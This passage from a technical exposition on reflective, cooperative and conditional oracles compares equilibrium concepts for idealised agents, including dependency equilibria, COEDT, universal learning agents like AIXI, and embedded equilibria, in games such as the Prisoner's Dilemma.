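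Requiring Pareto efficiency still leaves a continuum of cooperative oracles. The infinitely many truth-tellers used to count reflective oracles can all be given constant utility functions, and any pattern of consistent answers about them is then efficient.

### Objections to the notion of dependency

Garrabrant's definition treats dependence between players as all or nothing, so even a tiny effect counts. A commenter on the 2017 post changed the example so that the third player must give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to one of the prisoners and chooses which one. Each prisoner's payoff now depends on the third player's action, so all three belong to the same group. The third player's payoff is still minus the sum of the others', so any joint gain for the prisoners is a loss for the third. Every common probability of cooperation is again a stratified optimum, and a cooperative oracle may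 have the matching programs defect. Garrabrant agreed with the objection and said his group had not worked out how to deal with it.

In the comments on *Cooperative Oracles*, another reader suggested measuring dependency by "swing", the difference between the highest and lowest utility that one player's actions can give another. With the payoffs used here, each prisoner can change the other's payoff by 3, while the third player can change a prisoner's payoff by only 10⁻¹⁰. A rule could ignore swings below some cut-off, but utilities have no natural scale on which to set one. Small effects can also add up, since ten billion players who each control a gift of 10⁻¹⁰ can together change a payoff by 1.

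Another suggestion was to require that no group of players can raise their own payoffs by acting together, whatever everyone else does. A commenter noted that this is close to the core, a standard concept in the theory of coalitions. The requirement works in the tiny gift example, because two prisoners who both cooperate get at least 3 each whatever the third player does. But some games have no outcome that meets it. If three players divide a sum of money by majority vote, two of them could always agree on a different split that gives both of them more. An oracle has to give some answer about such a game, so it couldn't always meet the requirement.

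A program's dependencies also follow from how it is written, even when they have no effect on what it does. The 2017 introduction calls dependency a "clunky syntactic notion". Suppose one of the matching programs queries the oracle about the jailer and ignores the answer. It behaves as before, but it now depends on the jailer, whose losses can block the move to full cooperation. A reader of Diffractor's post pointed out that a program can bring in any preferences this way, by querying the oracle about a player that does nothing and has whatever utility function the programmer likes.

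A program can sometimes remove a dependency too, by running another player's code instead of querying the oracle about that player. It then makes only the queries that this code makes. Diffractor accepted that this works in some cases, but not when three players all query the oracle about each other. The first player can replace its query about the second with the second's code, but that code queries the oracle about the first and third players, and replacing those queries leads to an infinite regress.

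A better definition might use the functions that programs compute to determine whether one player's behaviour really affects another's. Garrabrant planned a post on such alternatives, but it was one of the two that never appeared.

### Whether a program can approximate a cooperative oracle

No published result seems to show that any cooperative oracle is limit-computable. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is, but their search accepts any answers that pass its correctness tests, none of which checks for Pareto efficiency. Wyeth and colleagues list the computability of reflective oracles in general as a topic for further research.

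Adding an efficiency test to the search is difficult. The search can reject a wrong answer about a program by running that program for long enough. But to reject a set of answers as inefficient, it would have to establish that a better set is correct, and a better set that has passed every test so far may still fail a later one. Even identifying the players in a game can be hard, because no program can always determine whether another will ever make a particular query.

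Part of the problem is solvable. For best-responding agents in games with finite payoff tables, a program can compute an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, because the equilibrium conditions are a finite list of polynomial inequalities. As with any rule for selecting equilibria, one can build these choices into the oracle's answers about a standard version of each game, then use the search to fill in its other answers. The resulting oracle is limit-computable and efficient in the standard version of every such game. It may be inefficient if someone writes the players' programs differently, or in games between other kinds of programs.

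In *Distributed Cooperation*, Diffractor describes a finite procedure that finds approximately efficient outcomes, though the players may change their strategies. It divides the possible combinations of strategies into small cells and judges each cell by the payoffs at its centre. In each round, a random assignment gives every player some already excluded cells to keep excluded. A player can then exclude more cells by changing its strategy so that it would never play its part in them, but it must start with the cell it likes least. Diffractor proves that while at least two cells remain, some assignment lets a player exclude one more cell.

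The last remaining cell is Pareto-efficient among the cells. If another cell were better for some player and worse for none, every player would rank it above the last cell, with ties broken in its favour, so no player could have excluded it first. One commenter doubted that the tie-breaking rule would follow from any general decision theory.

The commenter also found a more serious problem, which shows why approximation and efficiency are hard to combine. Suppose the procedure ends at a cell whose centre gives three players payoffs of 2, 2 and 3. The centre of another cell gives 100, 100 and 2.9999999, and a nearby point in that cell gives exactly 100, 100 and 3. In the real game, moving to that point would greatly benefit two players and leave the third no worse off. But the procedure compares only the centres, where the third player loses a ten-millionth of a unit, so it doesn't count the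 move as an improvement. Smaller cells reduce the rounding error but may not eliminate it.

Diffractor accepted the criticism and proposed the weaker aim of finding outcomes where no change would make every player better off by more than a small amount. Small errors can't invalidate that guarantee, but the outcome with payoffs 2, 2 and 3 may satisfy it, because the third player would gain nothing by moving.

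## Conditional oracles: agents that treat their own action as evidence

A cooperative oracle cannot make best-responding agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is their only fixed point. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) can have reason to cooperate, because it treats its own action as evidence about its opponent's. But it compares its average payoffs conditional on each action, and these averages are hard to define for an agent that can predict its own action.

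### Conditioning on an action that never happens

Suppose an evidential agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and has concluded that it will certainly take the $5. To evaluate the $10, it needs its average payoff in the cases where it takes the $10, but there are no such cases, so the average is zero divided by zero. If the agent's program turns that into a low number, the agent takes the $5, which confirms its prediction. Researchers at MIRI call this the "5 and 10" problem.

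Jessica Taylor's post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that an ordinary reflective oracle doesn't solve the problem. If the oracle may answer arbitrarily about events of probability zero, then at one fixed point the agent takes the $10 and expects something bad from the $5, and at another it takes the $5 and expects something bad from the $10. Exploration, or trying each action occasionally, gives accurate averages but lowers the agent's earnings, since an agent that takes the $5 one time in a hundred earns $9.95 on average instead of $10.

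Taylor noticed that the bad fixed point is extremely unstable. If the agent has any chance of taking the $10, its averages are correct and it prefers the $10.

### A query about two conditional probabilities

Taylor's conditional oracle, O, takes queries about four machines. O(M₁, N₁, M₂, N₂) compares the probability that M₁ returns 1, given that N₁ does, with the probability that M₂ returns 1, given that N₂ does. Cross-multiplying avoids the division. The oracle must answer 1 if

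P(M₁ = 1 and N₁ = 1) × P(N₂ = 1) > P(M₂ = 1 and N₂ = 1) × P(N₁ = 1),

and 0 if the inequality is reversed. If N₁ never returns 1, both sides are zero and either answer is allowed.

As in Taylor's reflective oracle distributions, each oracle is deterministic, and every machine uses the same oracle, drawn once from a distribution Q. The probabilities in a query are averages over Q.

Let A be the agent and U a program that runs the agent's world and returns 1 or 0 as its utility. (U can flip coins to represent utilities in between.) The agent returns O(U, A, U, 1 − A), so it takes action 1 if U is more likely to return 1 given action 1 than given action 0. Taylor calls this agent COEDT, for conditional-oracle EDT.

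In the 5 and 10 problem, let action 1 be taking the $10, and let U return 1 if the agent takes the $10 and 0 otherwise. If the agent takes the $10 with probability q, the left side of the inequality is q(1 − q) and the right side is 0, so the oracle must answer 1 whenever q is strictly between 0 and 1. But at q = 0 the two sides are equal, so the oracle may answer 0 and the agent may take the $5 every time.

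On the square used earlier for the liar machine, this graph runs along the top edge, with a vertical segment at each end where the tie allows any answer. It meets the diagonal at 0 and at 1. Taylor removes the fixed point at 0 by changing what counts as a correct answer there. The new rule starts from fully mixed distributions, which give every possible oracle some chance of being drawn, and takes limits to cover all others. The correct answer is 1 as q shrinks towards 0, so it is also 1 at q = 0. The only remaining fixed point is q = 1, so the agent always takes the $10 without ever having to try the $5.

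In general, Q′ is a correction of Q if some sequence of fully mixed distributions approaches Q while their corrections approach Q′. Taylor also counts averages of such corrections, so that Kakutani's theorem applies. Q is reflective if it is a correction of itself. Taylor proves that a reflective distribution exists for any finite set of machines that always halt and query the oracle only about each other, and leaves the question open for infinite sets. The method resembles trembling-hand perfection, but the nearby distributions don't have to be reflective.

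### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two COEDT agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma under a reflective distribution over conditional oracles, and all four outcomes have positive probability. Each player's average payoff conditional on each action is then well defined, and the oracle must recommend the action with the higher average. Since each player sometimes takes each action, the averages for that player's two actions must be equal. Such a distribution over outcomes is called a fully mixed conditional equilibrium. Conversely, every fully mixed conditional equilibrium results from some reflective distribution, because ties leave the oracle free to answer the players' queries either way.

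Let u be the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the player cooperates, and v the probability that it cooperates given that the player defects. Cooperating earns 3u on average, and defecting earns 4v + (1 − v), which is 1 + 3v. The two are equal when

u − v = 1/3.

If both players cooperate with the same probability s, then u − v is the correlation between their actions. The condition gives u = 1/3 + 2s/3 and v = 2s/3, and each player earns 1 + 2s.

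| Each cooperates | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect | Opponent cooperates, given defection | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 12% | 84% | 7% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 84% | 12% | 4% | 60% | 2.80 |
| 99% | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 66% | 2.98 |

The curve runs from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. As the probability of defection approaches zero, v approaches 2/3, so a defector expects the opponent to cooperate two times in three. Defecting then earns 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 3, the same as cooperating.

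At the end of the curve nobody defects, but cooperation still depends on what a defector would expect. It can be sustained as long as v, the probability that a defector meets a cooperator, is at most 2/3. If defectors in the nearby distributions met cooperators 90% of the time, defecting would earn 3.7 and the oracle would have to recommend it. Mutual defection likewise depends on what a cooperator would expect. If the players' rare departures from it are independent, a player who cooperates expects the opponent to defect, which gives an expected payoff of 0 instead of 1.

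In a correlated equilibrium, a player who receives the answer "cooperate" compares a payoff of 3u for cooperating with 1 + 3u for defecting. Defecting always gives the higher payoff, so cooperation is ruled out. A COEDT agent instead compares 3u with 1 + 3v, because it treats defecting as evidence that the opponent received a different answer.

Two players that run exactly the same program always cooperate. They put the same query to the same deterministic oracle, so their actions always match. Cooperating therefore earns 3 and defecting earns 1 under every fully mixed distribution. If one copy contains an extra instruction that does nothing, the queries differ and mutual defection becomes possible again.

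Taylor asked whether the reflective distributions form a convex set, as they do for the earlier oracles with a shared draw. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that they don't. If a coin toss chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, both actions occur and the players always match. Defecting then earns 1 and cooperating earns 3, so "defect" is a wrong answer.

### Stag Hunt and Chicken

Evidential hunters can still end up hunting hare. In a fully mixed equilibrium, a hunter who goes for stag must expect the other to join in with probability 3/4, which makes stag and hare equally attractive. This condition gives a line of equilibria that all pay each hunter 3. At one end both hunters always hunt hare, and at the other they hunt stag together 60% of the time and one of them hunts it alone the other 40%. Always hunting stag together, which pays each hunter 4, is also an equilibrium,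 but it is not on this line.

In one version of Chicken, swerving always pays 4, while going straight pays 5 if the other driver swerves and 0 in a crash. The fully mixed equilibria again form a line, along which each driver earns 4 on average. At one end both drivers always swerve, and at the other they crash one time in nine. The two outcomes where one driver goes straight and the other swerves are also equilibria. The drivers would do slightly better if each independently went straight 10% of the time, which would pay 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05. But against such a driver, going straight pays 4.5 and swerving pays 4, so the oracle would have to tell both to go straight. COEDT can't settle on 10% because it compares single actions rather than probabilities of taking them.

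### Earlier definitions and the problem of probability zero

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defined nearly the same equilibria, without using oracles, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003). In a dependency equilibrium, the players' actions may be correlated, and every action a player takes with positive probability must maximise that player's expected utility conditional on taking it.

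This simple version has the same difficulty as the 5 and 10 problem, because an action with probability zero has no conditional expected utility. Spohn fixes this by requiring the equilibrium to be the limit of a sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability, and by comparing actions using the limits of their conditional expected utilities along that sequence.

Taylor and the other participants in the 2015 Stanford workshop tried a similar repair for what they called evidential equilibria. To show that mutual cooperation qualified, they gave mutual defection a small probability ε and mutual cooperation the rest, then let ε shrink to zero. A commenter noticed that the definition reduced to a much simpler condition, that for each action a player might switch to, the other players could do something that made the switch unprofitable. Taylor agreed that the definition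 was probably wrong and suggested accepting only limits of distributions in which every outcome has positive probability and every player already maximises. This also fails, because in the 5 and 10 problem the agent would have to take each bill with positive probability and be indifferent between them, so there would be no equilibrium. Conditional oracles avoid this because the nearby distributions don't have to be equilibria.

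A related problem arises in Portakal and Windisch (2024), *Dependency equilibria: Boundary cases and their real algebraic geometry*, which requires the limiting payoffs of a player's actions to be equal, where Spohn requires only that no unused action be better. This stricter requirement excludes some Nash equilibria. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together, and each gets 2 at their favourite concert, 1 at the other's and 0 if they go separately. Both always choosing Bach is a Nash equilibrium, but the Bach lover gets 2 and could get at most 1 by switching, so the payoffs can't be equal. To restore Nash equilibria, Portakal and Windisch let the approximating sequences include arrays that are not probability distributions. This change also makes it an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma for one player to cooperate while the other defects, but only as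 a limit of arrays with negative entries. The cooperator earns 0 and would earn at least 1 by defecting, so neither Spohn's definition nor a conditional oracle allows this outcome.

### How much evidential reasoning permits

Spohn proves that any pair of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. The proof mixes the pair with a small probability of the Nash equilibrium, then shrinks that probability to zero. If a player departs from the pair, the opponent must be playing its Nash strategy, so the player earns no more than the Nash payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects therefore expects the opponent to defect too.

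The rule allows some good outcomes. In Aumann's version of Chicken, both drivers swerving is a dependency equilibrium that gives each a payoff of 6, while the best symmetric correlated equilibrium gives each 5.25.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, extends the result to games with many players who are uncertain about one another's goals. The paper concerns the idea that people could benefit from cooperating with similar agents in distant parts of the universe, whom they can't affect. Treutlein says that dependency equilibria aren't constrained much, and compares the result to the folk theorems for repeated games, which show that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria if players punish one another for deviating. To choose among dependency equilibria, Treutlein uses bargaining theory and suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a natural focal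 point.

Spohn's equilibria can also be bad for both players. In one equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky, the two people always go to different concerts and get a payoff of 0, while even the mixed Nash equilibrium gives each an expected payoff of 2/3. Each believes that whichever concert they chose, the other person would be at the other one, so neither choice looks better.

In Matching Pennies, each player wins half the time under every ordinary reflective oracle. Under a conditional oracle, the players' choices can match with any probability, as long as each plays heads half the time. If they always match, Odd, the player who wins when the choices differ, loses every game. Odd knows this but has no reason to switch, because it expects to lose with either choice.

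In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a second curve of equilibria, on which the players' payoffs add up to 4 and range from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3. The player who cooperates more often earns less. Mutual cooperation is still the only Pareto-efficient equilibrium, since no other gives either player more than 3. An efficiency rule like the one for cooperative oracles would therefore select it, but someone still has to impose that rule. When the players reasoned causally, the rule could not select cooperation because mutual defection was the only equilibrium. Taylor lists Pareto-optimality results for COEDT as an open question.

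The set to choose from grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 possible outcomes, so 1,023 probabilities can vary freely. Requiring each player to be indifferent between their two actions adds only ten equations. By Portakal and Windisch's count, the fully mixed equilibria of a typical game of this size, where there are any, form a set with 1,013 dimensions, whereas the Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a way to narrow this gap, using a graph to specify which players' actions may depend on one another.

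### Threats that are never carried out

Beliefs about events of probability zero can also hurt a single agent. COEDT handles more than two actions by splitting the agent into a chain of parts, each of which either takes one action or passes control to the next. Taylor first argued that this was safe, then added a note that it sometimes fails.

Suppose the first part can take an action worth 0 or pass control to the second part, which then chooses between actions worth 1/2 and 1. The second part may choose 1/2 every time if, in the nearby distributions, the first part nearly always takes the 0 whenever the second part would choose 1. Choosing 1 then looks worth about 0. The first part passes control with probability 1, so it never carries out this threat. The two parts have the same goal, but they get 1/2 when they could get 1.

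Players with identical interests can get stuck in the same way. A commenter on Abram Demski's work on COEDT noted the resemblance to folk theorems, which also allow players with the same goals to do badly because each would punish the others for changing course. The commenter suspected that COEDT might have its own folk theorem, but it may be impossible to threaten everyone with the worst punishment at once, because a player considering an action of probability zero may be either facing punishment or punishing someone else. Demski also doubted that COEDT alone would give the right counterfactuals for games.

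### When causal and evidential agents agree

Demski, who posts as abramdemski, also argues that an evidential agent with enough self-knowledge would behave like a causal one. The proof in *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* represents a decision as a network of causes and effects and makes four assumptions:

- The causal and evidential agents use the same network, and each favours the actions that its own theory ranks highest.
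- Every action has at least a small probability, so that conditional averages exist.
- The agent knows its own mixed strategy.
- Nothing except this strategy directly influences which action it takes.

Under these assumptions, an agent that already knows its strategy learns nothing about the causes of that strategy from seeing which action results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, u and v are then equal and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so both kinds of agent defect. Demski describes the proof as a version of the tickle defence, Ellery Eells's argument about Newcomb's Problem.

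COEDT agents can cooperate because they violate the last assumption. They know the distribution Q but not which oracle has been drawn from it, and the draw influences both players' actions. If each player drew its own oracle independently, u and v would be equal and both would always defect. The shared draw is a common cause of the two decisions. Spohn appeals to the possibility of such a cause to answer the objection that dependency equilibria require each player's action to cause the other's. Treutlein considers it too restrictive to assume that players have the same conditional beliefs unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings this about. A shared conditional oracle would also give players the same conditional beliefs, but the sharing is itself an assumption.

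Demski later used Taylor's limits to drop the requirement that every action have positive probability. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (abramdemski, 2018), Demski calls the assumption about what influences the action the hardest to accept. For example, anyone unsure what two distant copies of a deterministic agent will do should expect their actions to match, although neither action causes the other.

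Demski also became less confident in the argument because of a case called XOR Blackmail, which the network can't represent. A reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for money only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. Paying is good evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. A causal agent refuses, because paying doesn't remove termites. Self-knowledge doesn't seem to remove this difference between the two theories.

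If Demski's argument is right where it applies, changing how agents evaluate their actions won't produce cooperation. Demski concludes that cooperation has to come from other methods, including bargaining and cooperative oracles.

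## Universal learning agents: what the oracle and the prior each settle

The agents in the earlier sections know which programs they are playing against. An agent that must learn this during play also needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses before it observes anything. Its prior can determine whether it cooperates or defects, even where the choice of oracle makes no difference.

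AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of such a learner. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program can generate. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, that environment has a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler environments start out more probable. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. But no program can compute what AIXI does, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses. Adding the second agent to the first one's hypotheses changes the first one's best strategy, which then has to be added to the second one's hypotheses, and so on. A reflective oracle ends this regress because, if the hypotheses are all the programs that can call the oracle, the agent that best-responds to them is also one of those programs.

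In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which roughly means that each gives some positive probability to what the others actually do. Leike and colleagues proved a result in 2016 for agents who don't know the game and who explore by picking a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting on it for a while. These agents become ever more likely to play nearly best responses to each other. Wyeth and colleagues proved that in a known game, repeated forever with every move visible, purely Bayesian players eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Neither result determines which equilibrium the players approach.

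### Cooperation and defection in the repeated game

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so they value a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. A player using a grim trigger strategy cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. If both players use it, each gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is worth at least as much when γ is 1/3 or more, so permanent cooperation is then an equilibrium. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor, because cooperating with an opponent that always defects only lowers a player's payoff by 1 each time.

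When the players know each other's programs, the oracle chooses between these equilibria, as it does in the Stag Hunt. In Wyeth and colleagues' construction for games with many moves, a comparison machine weighs the long-run values of the actions after each possible history. Let γ be 1/2, let action 1 be cooperating, and express each value as a discounted average per round:

| Expected play | Value of cooperating now | Value of defecting now | Machine returns 1 with probability |
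|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, nobody has defected | 3 | 2.5 | 9/16 |
| Grim trigger, someone has defected | 0.5 | 1 | 7/16 |
| Permanent defection, any history | 0.5 | 1 | 7/16 |

In the first row the oracle must answer "cooperate", and in the other two it must answer "defect", as the players expected in each case. Both patterns of play are therefore consistent, and either extends to a full reflective oracle. In the one-shot game every oracle leads these agents to defect, but when patient players repeat the game, an oracle can select a good fixed point.

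### How prior beliefs end cooperation

Learners who don't know each other's strategies also depend on their priors. Wyeth and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Kalai and Lehrer, in which each player considers only variations on grim trigger. Each variation cooperates until some fixed round, or indefinitely, but defects forever once anyone has defected. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, one of them is a best response. So if two such players each give every strategy positive probability, their beliefs have a grain of truth.

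The example has no numbers, but the payoffs used here supply them. Suppose a player gives probability h to the opponent starting to defect in round 10, and nearly all the rest to the opponent never defecting first. The player can get ahead of the expected defection by defecting in round 9. With γ at 1/2, compare what each plan earns from round 9 on, over and above permanent defection:

- Defecting in round 9 earns an extra 3 in that round and nothing afterwards.
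- Cooperating throughout earns an extra 2 in round 9. From round 10, it earns an extra 2 per round if the opponent keeps cooperating, which is worth 4 in total, and loses 1 if the opponent defects. The plan is worth 2 + (4(1 − h) − h)/2, or 4 − 2.5h.

The player defects in round 9 if h is above 0.4. The third plan, waiting until round 10 to defect, doesn't change this threshold. A more patient player has more to lose, so the threshold rises to about 0.9 when γ is 0.9.

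Suppose both players have γ = 1/2 and h = 0.5. Both cooperate for eight rounds and defect in round 9, each expecting the other to cooperate once more. They never find out what would have happened in round 10. From then on, each correctly predicts that the other will always defect, and their play is a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, as the convergence theorem requires. If both had h = 0.3, they would have cooperated forever, and the theorem would still have held. How an oracle breaks ties matters here only if h is exactly at the threshold.

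### What the oracle adds to the prior

Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs about one another, while the prior sets the weight of each program. But the two roles overlap when the prior covers all programs, because the oracle can also assign any strategy to a program that never halts.

Suppose a tenth of a player's prior weight lies on such programs. One oracle may treat all of them as grim trigger players that start defecting in round 10, and another may treat them as players that never defect first. If the programs that halt contribute 0.35 to h, then h is 0.45 under the first oracle and 0.35 under the second. A player with γ = 1/2 then stops cooperating in round 9 under the first oracle but keeps cooperating under the second, although the prior over programs is the same.

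This freedom also helps the convergence theorem hold. In Matching Pennies, a Bayesian player randomises only if it values both actions exactly equally. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that after small random changes to the payoffs, such ties almost never occur, and rational players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set-up does not allow changing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs, through the programs that don't halt, to make the two values exactly equal.

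None of the convergence theorems favours cooperation. The one for purely Bayesian players is consistent with any approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, including permanent cooperation and permanent defection. The one for exploring agents compares each agent with the best it could still do from the present point in the game, so past losses don't count. Suppose an exploring agent tries defecting against a grim trigger player. The other player then defects forever, and the agent's average payoff falls from 3 to 1. But defecting is now the agent's best response, so it still counts as optimal once it has learned this.

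### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its environment but plans its own actions without predicting them. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions too. Each hypothesis such an agent considers is a "universe", a single process that generates the agent's actions and everything it observes, including the behaviour of other agents. The agent therefore updates its beliefs after taking an action, just as it does after an observation. Universes in which it was likely to take that action gain weight, and the others lose weight.

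Such an agent compares its options using these updated beliefs. If it has a copy in many of the universes where it cooperates, then cooperating is evidence that another agent will cooperate too. This is evidential reasoning, as with Taylor's conditional oracles, but here the agent is uncertain about which universe it lives in rather than which oracle the agents share. In each universe the players may act independently given the history, and the link between their actions exists only in the agent's beliefs.

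Meulemans and colleagues measure the link with information theory. Let w be the prior, π the agent's policy and ν the rest of the universe. The similarity between π and ν is

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))],

which is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. The average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, or how much one learns about either from knowing the other. If policy and environment are independent in the prior, an agent of this kind behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

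A little shared information can be enough for cooperation. Suppose an agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and its policy is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect". Its opponent is a copy with probability α and otherwise tosses a fair coin, so their actions match with probability (1 + α)/2. An evidential agent cooperates when this probability is above 2/3, which requires α to be above 1/3. At α = 1/3, the policy and the environment share only about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit when the opponent is certain to be a copy. However, the number of bits doesn't show whether the link favours cooperation. An opponent that always does the opposite also shares 1 bit with the agent, but the agent defects against it.

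### Why a simplicity prior links agents to their surroundings

The link arises naturally if simple universes are more probable. Describing a universe with two identical agents takes only one agent program, while describing one with two unrelated agents takes two. If each program takes 100 bits, the descriptions are about 100 and 200 bits long, so the universe with the copy gets about 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a universe with any particular unrelated pair. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a prior of this kind, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information. They conclude that an agent following Occam's razor should give a high probability to facing a copy.

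The proof doesn't establish that this probability is high enough for cooperation in any particular game. Up to 2¹⁰⁰ different programs of 100 bits could play the other agent, and together they can make up for the small weight of each. The weight of copies relative to unrelated pairs then depends roughly on how many more bits it takes to write "run the same program again" than "run the program that follows". If it takes three more bits, copies start with about an eighth of the weight of unrelated pairs. The difference depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, so the choice of language influences whether agents cooperate, just as the numbering of queries influences what the limit-computable oracle selects.

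Another argument for a linked prior is that, on average, it predicts at least as well as the unlinked prior obtained by treating policy and environment as independent. But the average is weighted by the linked prior itself, so the argument will persuade only someone who already finds those weights reasonable. In universes where agents are less alike than the linked prior suggests, an agent that uses it may take longer to learn to predict well.

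### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibrium concepts for these agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, two conditions hold for each agent:

- **Best response:** the agent's policy maximises its expected reward according to its own beliefs, with each action it considers treated as evidence.
- **Uncontradicted beliefs:** the agent assigns the correct probabilities to everything that can happen under the policies the agents actually follow.

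The second condition doesn't restrict an agent's beliefs about what would follow an action it never takes, and different agents may hold different beliefs about this. As in Spohn's dependency equilibria, these beliefs come from a limit of distributions that give every action positive probability.

An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom by giving every agent the same distribution, q, over the universes that are possible in principle. An agent uses the true probabilities for actions it sometimes takes, and q for actions it never takes. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria lead to behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces.

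In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which outcomes qualify depends on q. As with conditional oracles, let u be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent cooperates, and v the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent defects, with both now given by q. Mutual cooperation again requires v to be at most 2/3. Mutual defection requires u to be at most 1/3, since cooperating would otherwise earn more than 1.

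| What q assumes about the opponent | u | v | Embedded equilibria among the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always matches the agent | 1 | 0 | Cooperation |
| It cooperates 10% of the time regardless | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both |
| It cooperates half the time regardless | 0.5 | 0.5 | Cooperation |
| It cooperates 90% of the time regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | Neither |

In the third row, q rules out defection even though it contains no link between the players, because an agent considering an action it never takes relies on q instead of what it knows about the opponent's actual policy. At mutual defection, an agent that considers cooperating therefore expects the opponent to cooperate half the time, which would earn it 1.5 on average. In the same way, cooperation can be an embedded equilibrium without any similarity between the players.

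The convergence theorem applies to games that repeat forever and in which every move is visible. It requires each agent's prior to contain a grain of truth about the actual universe and to give every finite history positive probability. Under these conditions, the agents eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If the agents also share the same prior, their behaviour comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

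This framework adds cooperative equilibria but does not select among them. Every Nash equilibrium is still an embedded equilibrium for some choice of q, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in games where agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for suitable beliefs, so the concept excludes hardly anything. For instance, an agent may believe that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, and so never test that belief.

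### When twins cooperate

In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, the prior selects the equilibrium. Two agents with the same prior play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation or fear later punishment, but both remember past moves and learn from them. Each assigns probability α to its opponent being an exact copy of itself, and probability 1 − α to the opponent's policy being drawn independently from the same pool as its own. In fact, the two agents are identical and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move.

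Let mₖ be the probability that a policy from the pool defects in each of the first k rounds against an opponent who also does. A copy is certain to match the agent's own moves, while an independent opponent would have had to defect k times by chance. After k rounds of mutual defection, each agent therefore believes that it faces a copy with probability

α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

This also equals the difference between the opponent's chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates and its chance if the agent defects. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better when the difference is above 1/3, which means that α must be above mₖ/(2 + mₖ). (With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use, the difference must be above 1/2.)

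Suppose a fifth of the policies in the pool always defect against a defector, and half of the others that are still defecting switch to cooperation in each round. The twins' behaviour then depends on α as follows:

| Prior probability of a copy | What both twins do |
|---|---|
| 40% | Cooperate from the first round |
| 20% | Defect twice, then cooperate for ever |
| 12% | Defect four times, then cooperate for ever |
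| 5% | Defect for ever |

Mutual defection can lead to cooperation because each matching move is further evidence that the opponent is a copy. In the last row, this evidence never becomes strong enough, because policies that always defect make up a fifth of the pool and would also produce an endless run of mutual defection. The prior probability of a copy must exceed 0.2/2.2, or about 9%, for cooperation to begin eventually. Eventual cooperation and permanent defection both satisfy the convergence theorem. The example works without an oracle, since the pool can consist of ordinary policies.

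This cooperation also does not depend on evidential reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues describe ordinary Bayesian agents that have the same thresholds and end up cooperating in the same way. These agents give probability α to an environment that copies whatever move they make, rather than to the opponent being a copy of them. They cooperate because they think it will cause the opponent to cooperate. This belief is false, but nothing they observe ever contradicts it. Expecting a copy of oneself can be justified by the simplicity of a universe with two identical agents, but it is harder to find a reason to expect an environment that copies one's moves.

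Meulemans and colleagues also propose an oracle with less freedom than the reflective oracle. It answers queries about a single predictor, the weighted mixture of all programs that use that same oracle. Programs that never halt add nothing to the mixture, so the oracle has no missing probability to assign. However, all the agents must share one prior, and each program must limit its oracle calls in advance, so the agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. It is unclear whether the prior determines this predictor uniquely. If several predictors are consistent with the same prior, one would again have to be selected by some other means.

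### Self-reflective AIXI and the cooperative oracle

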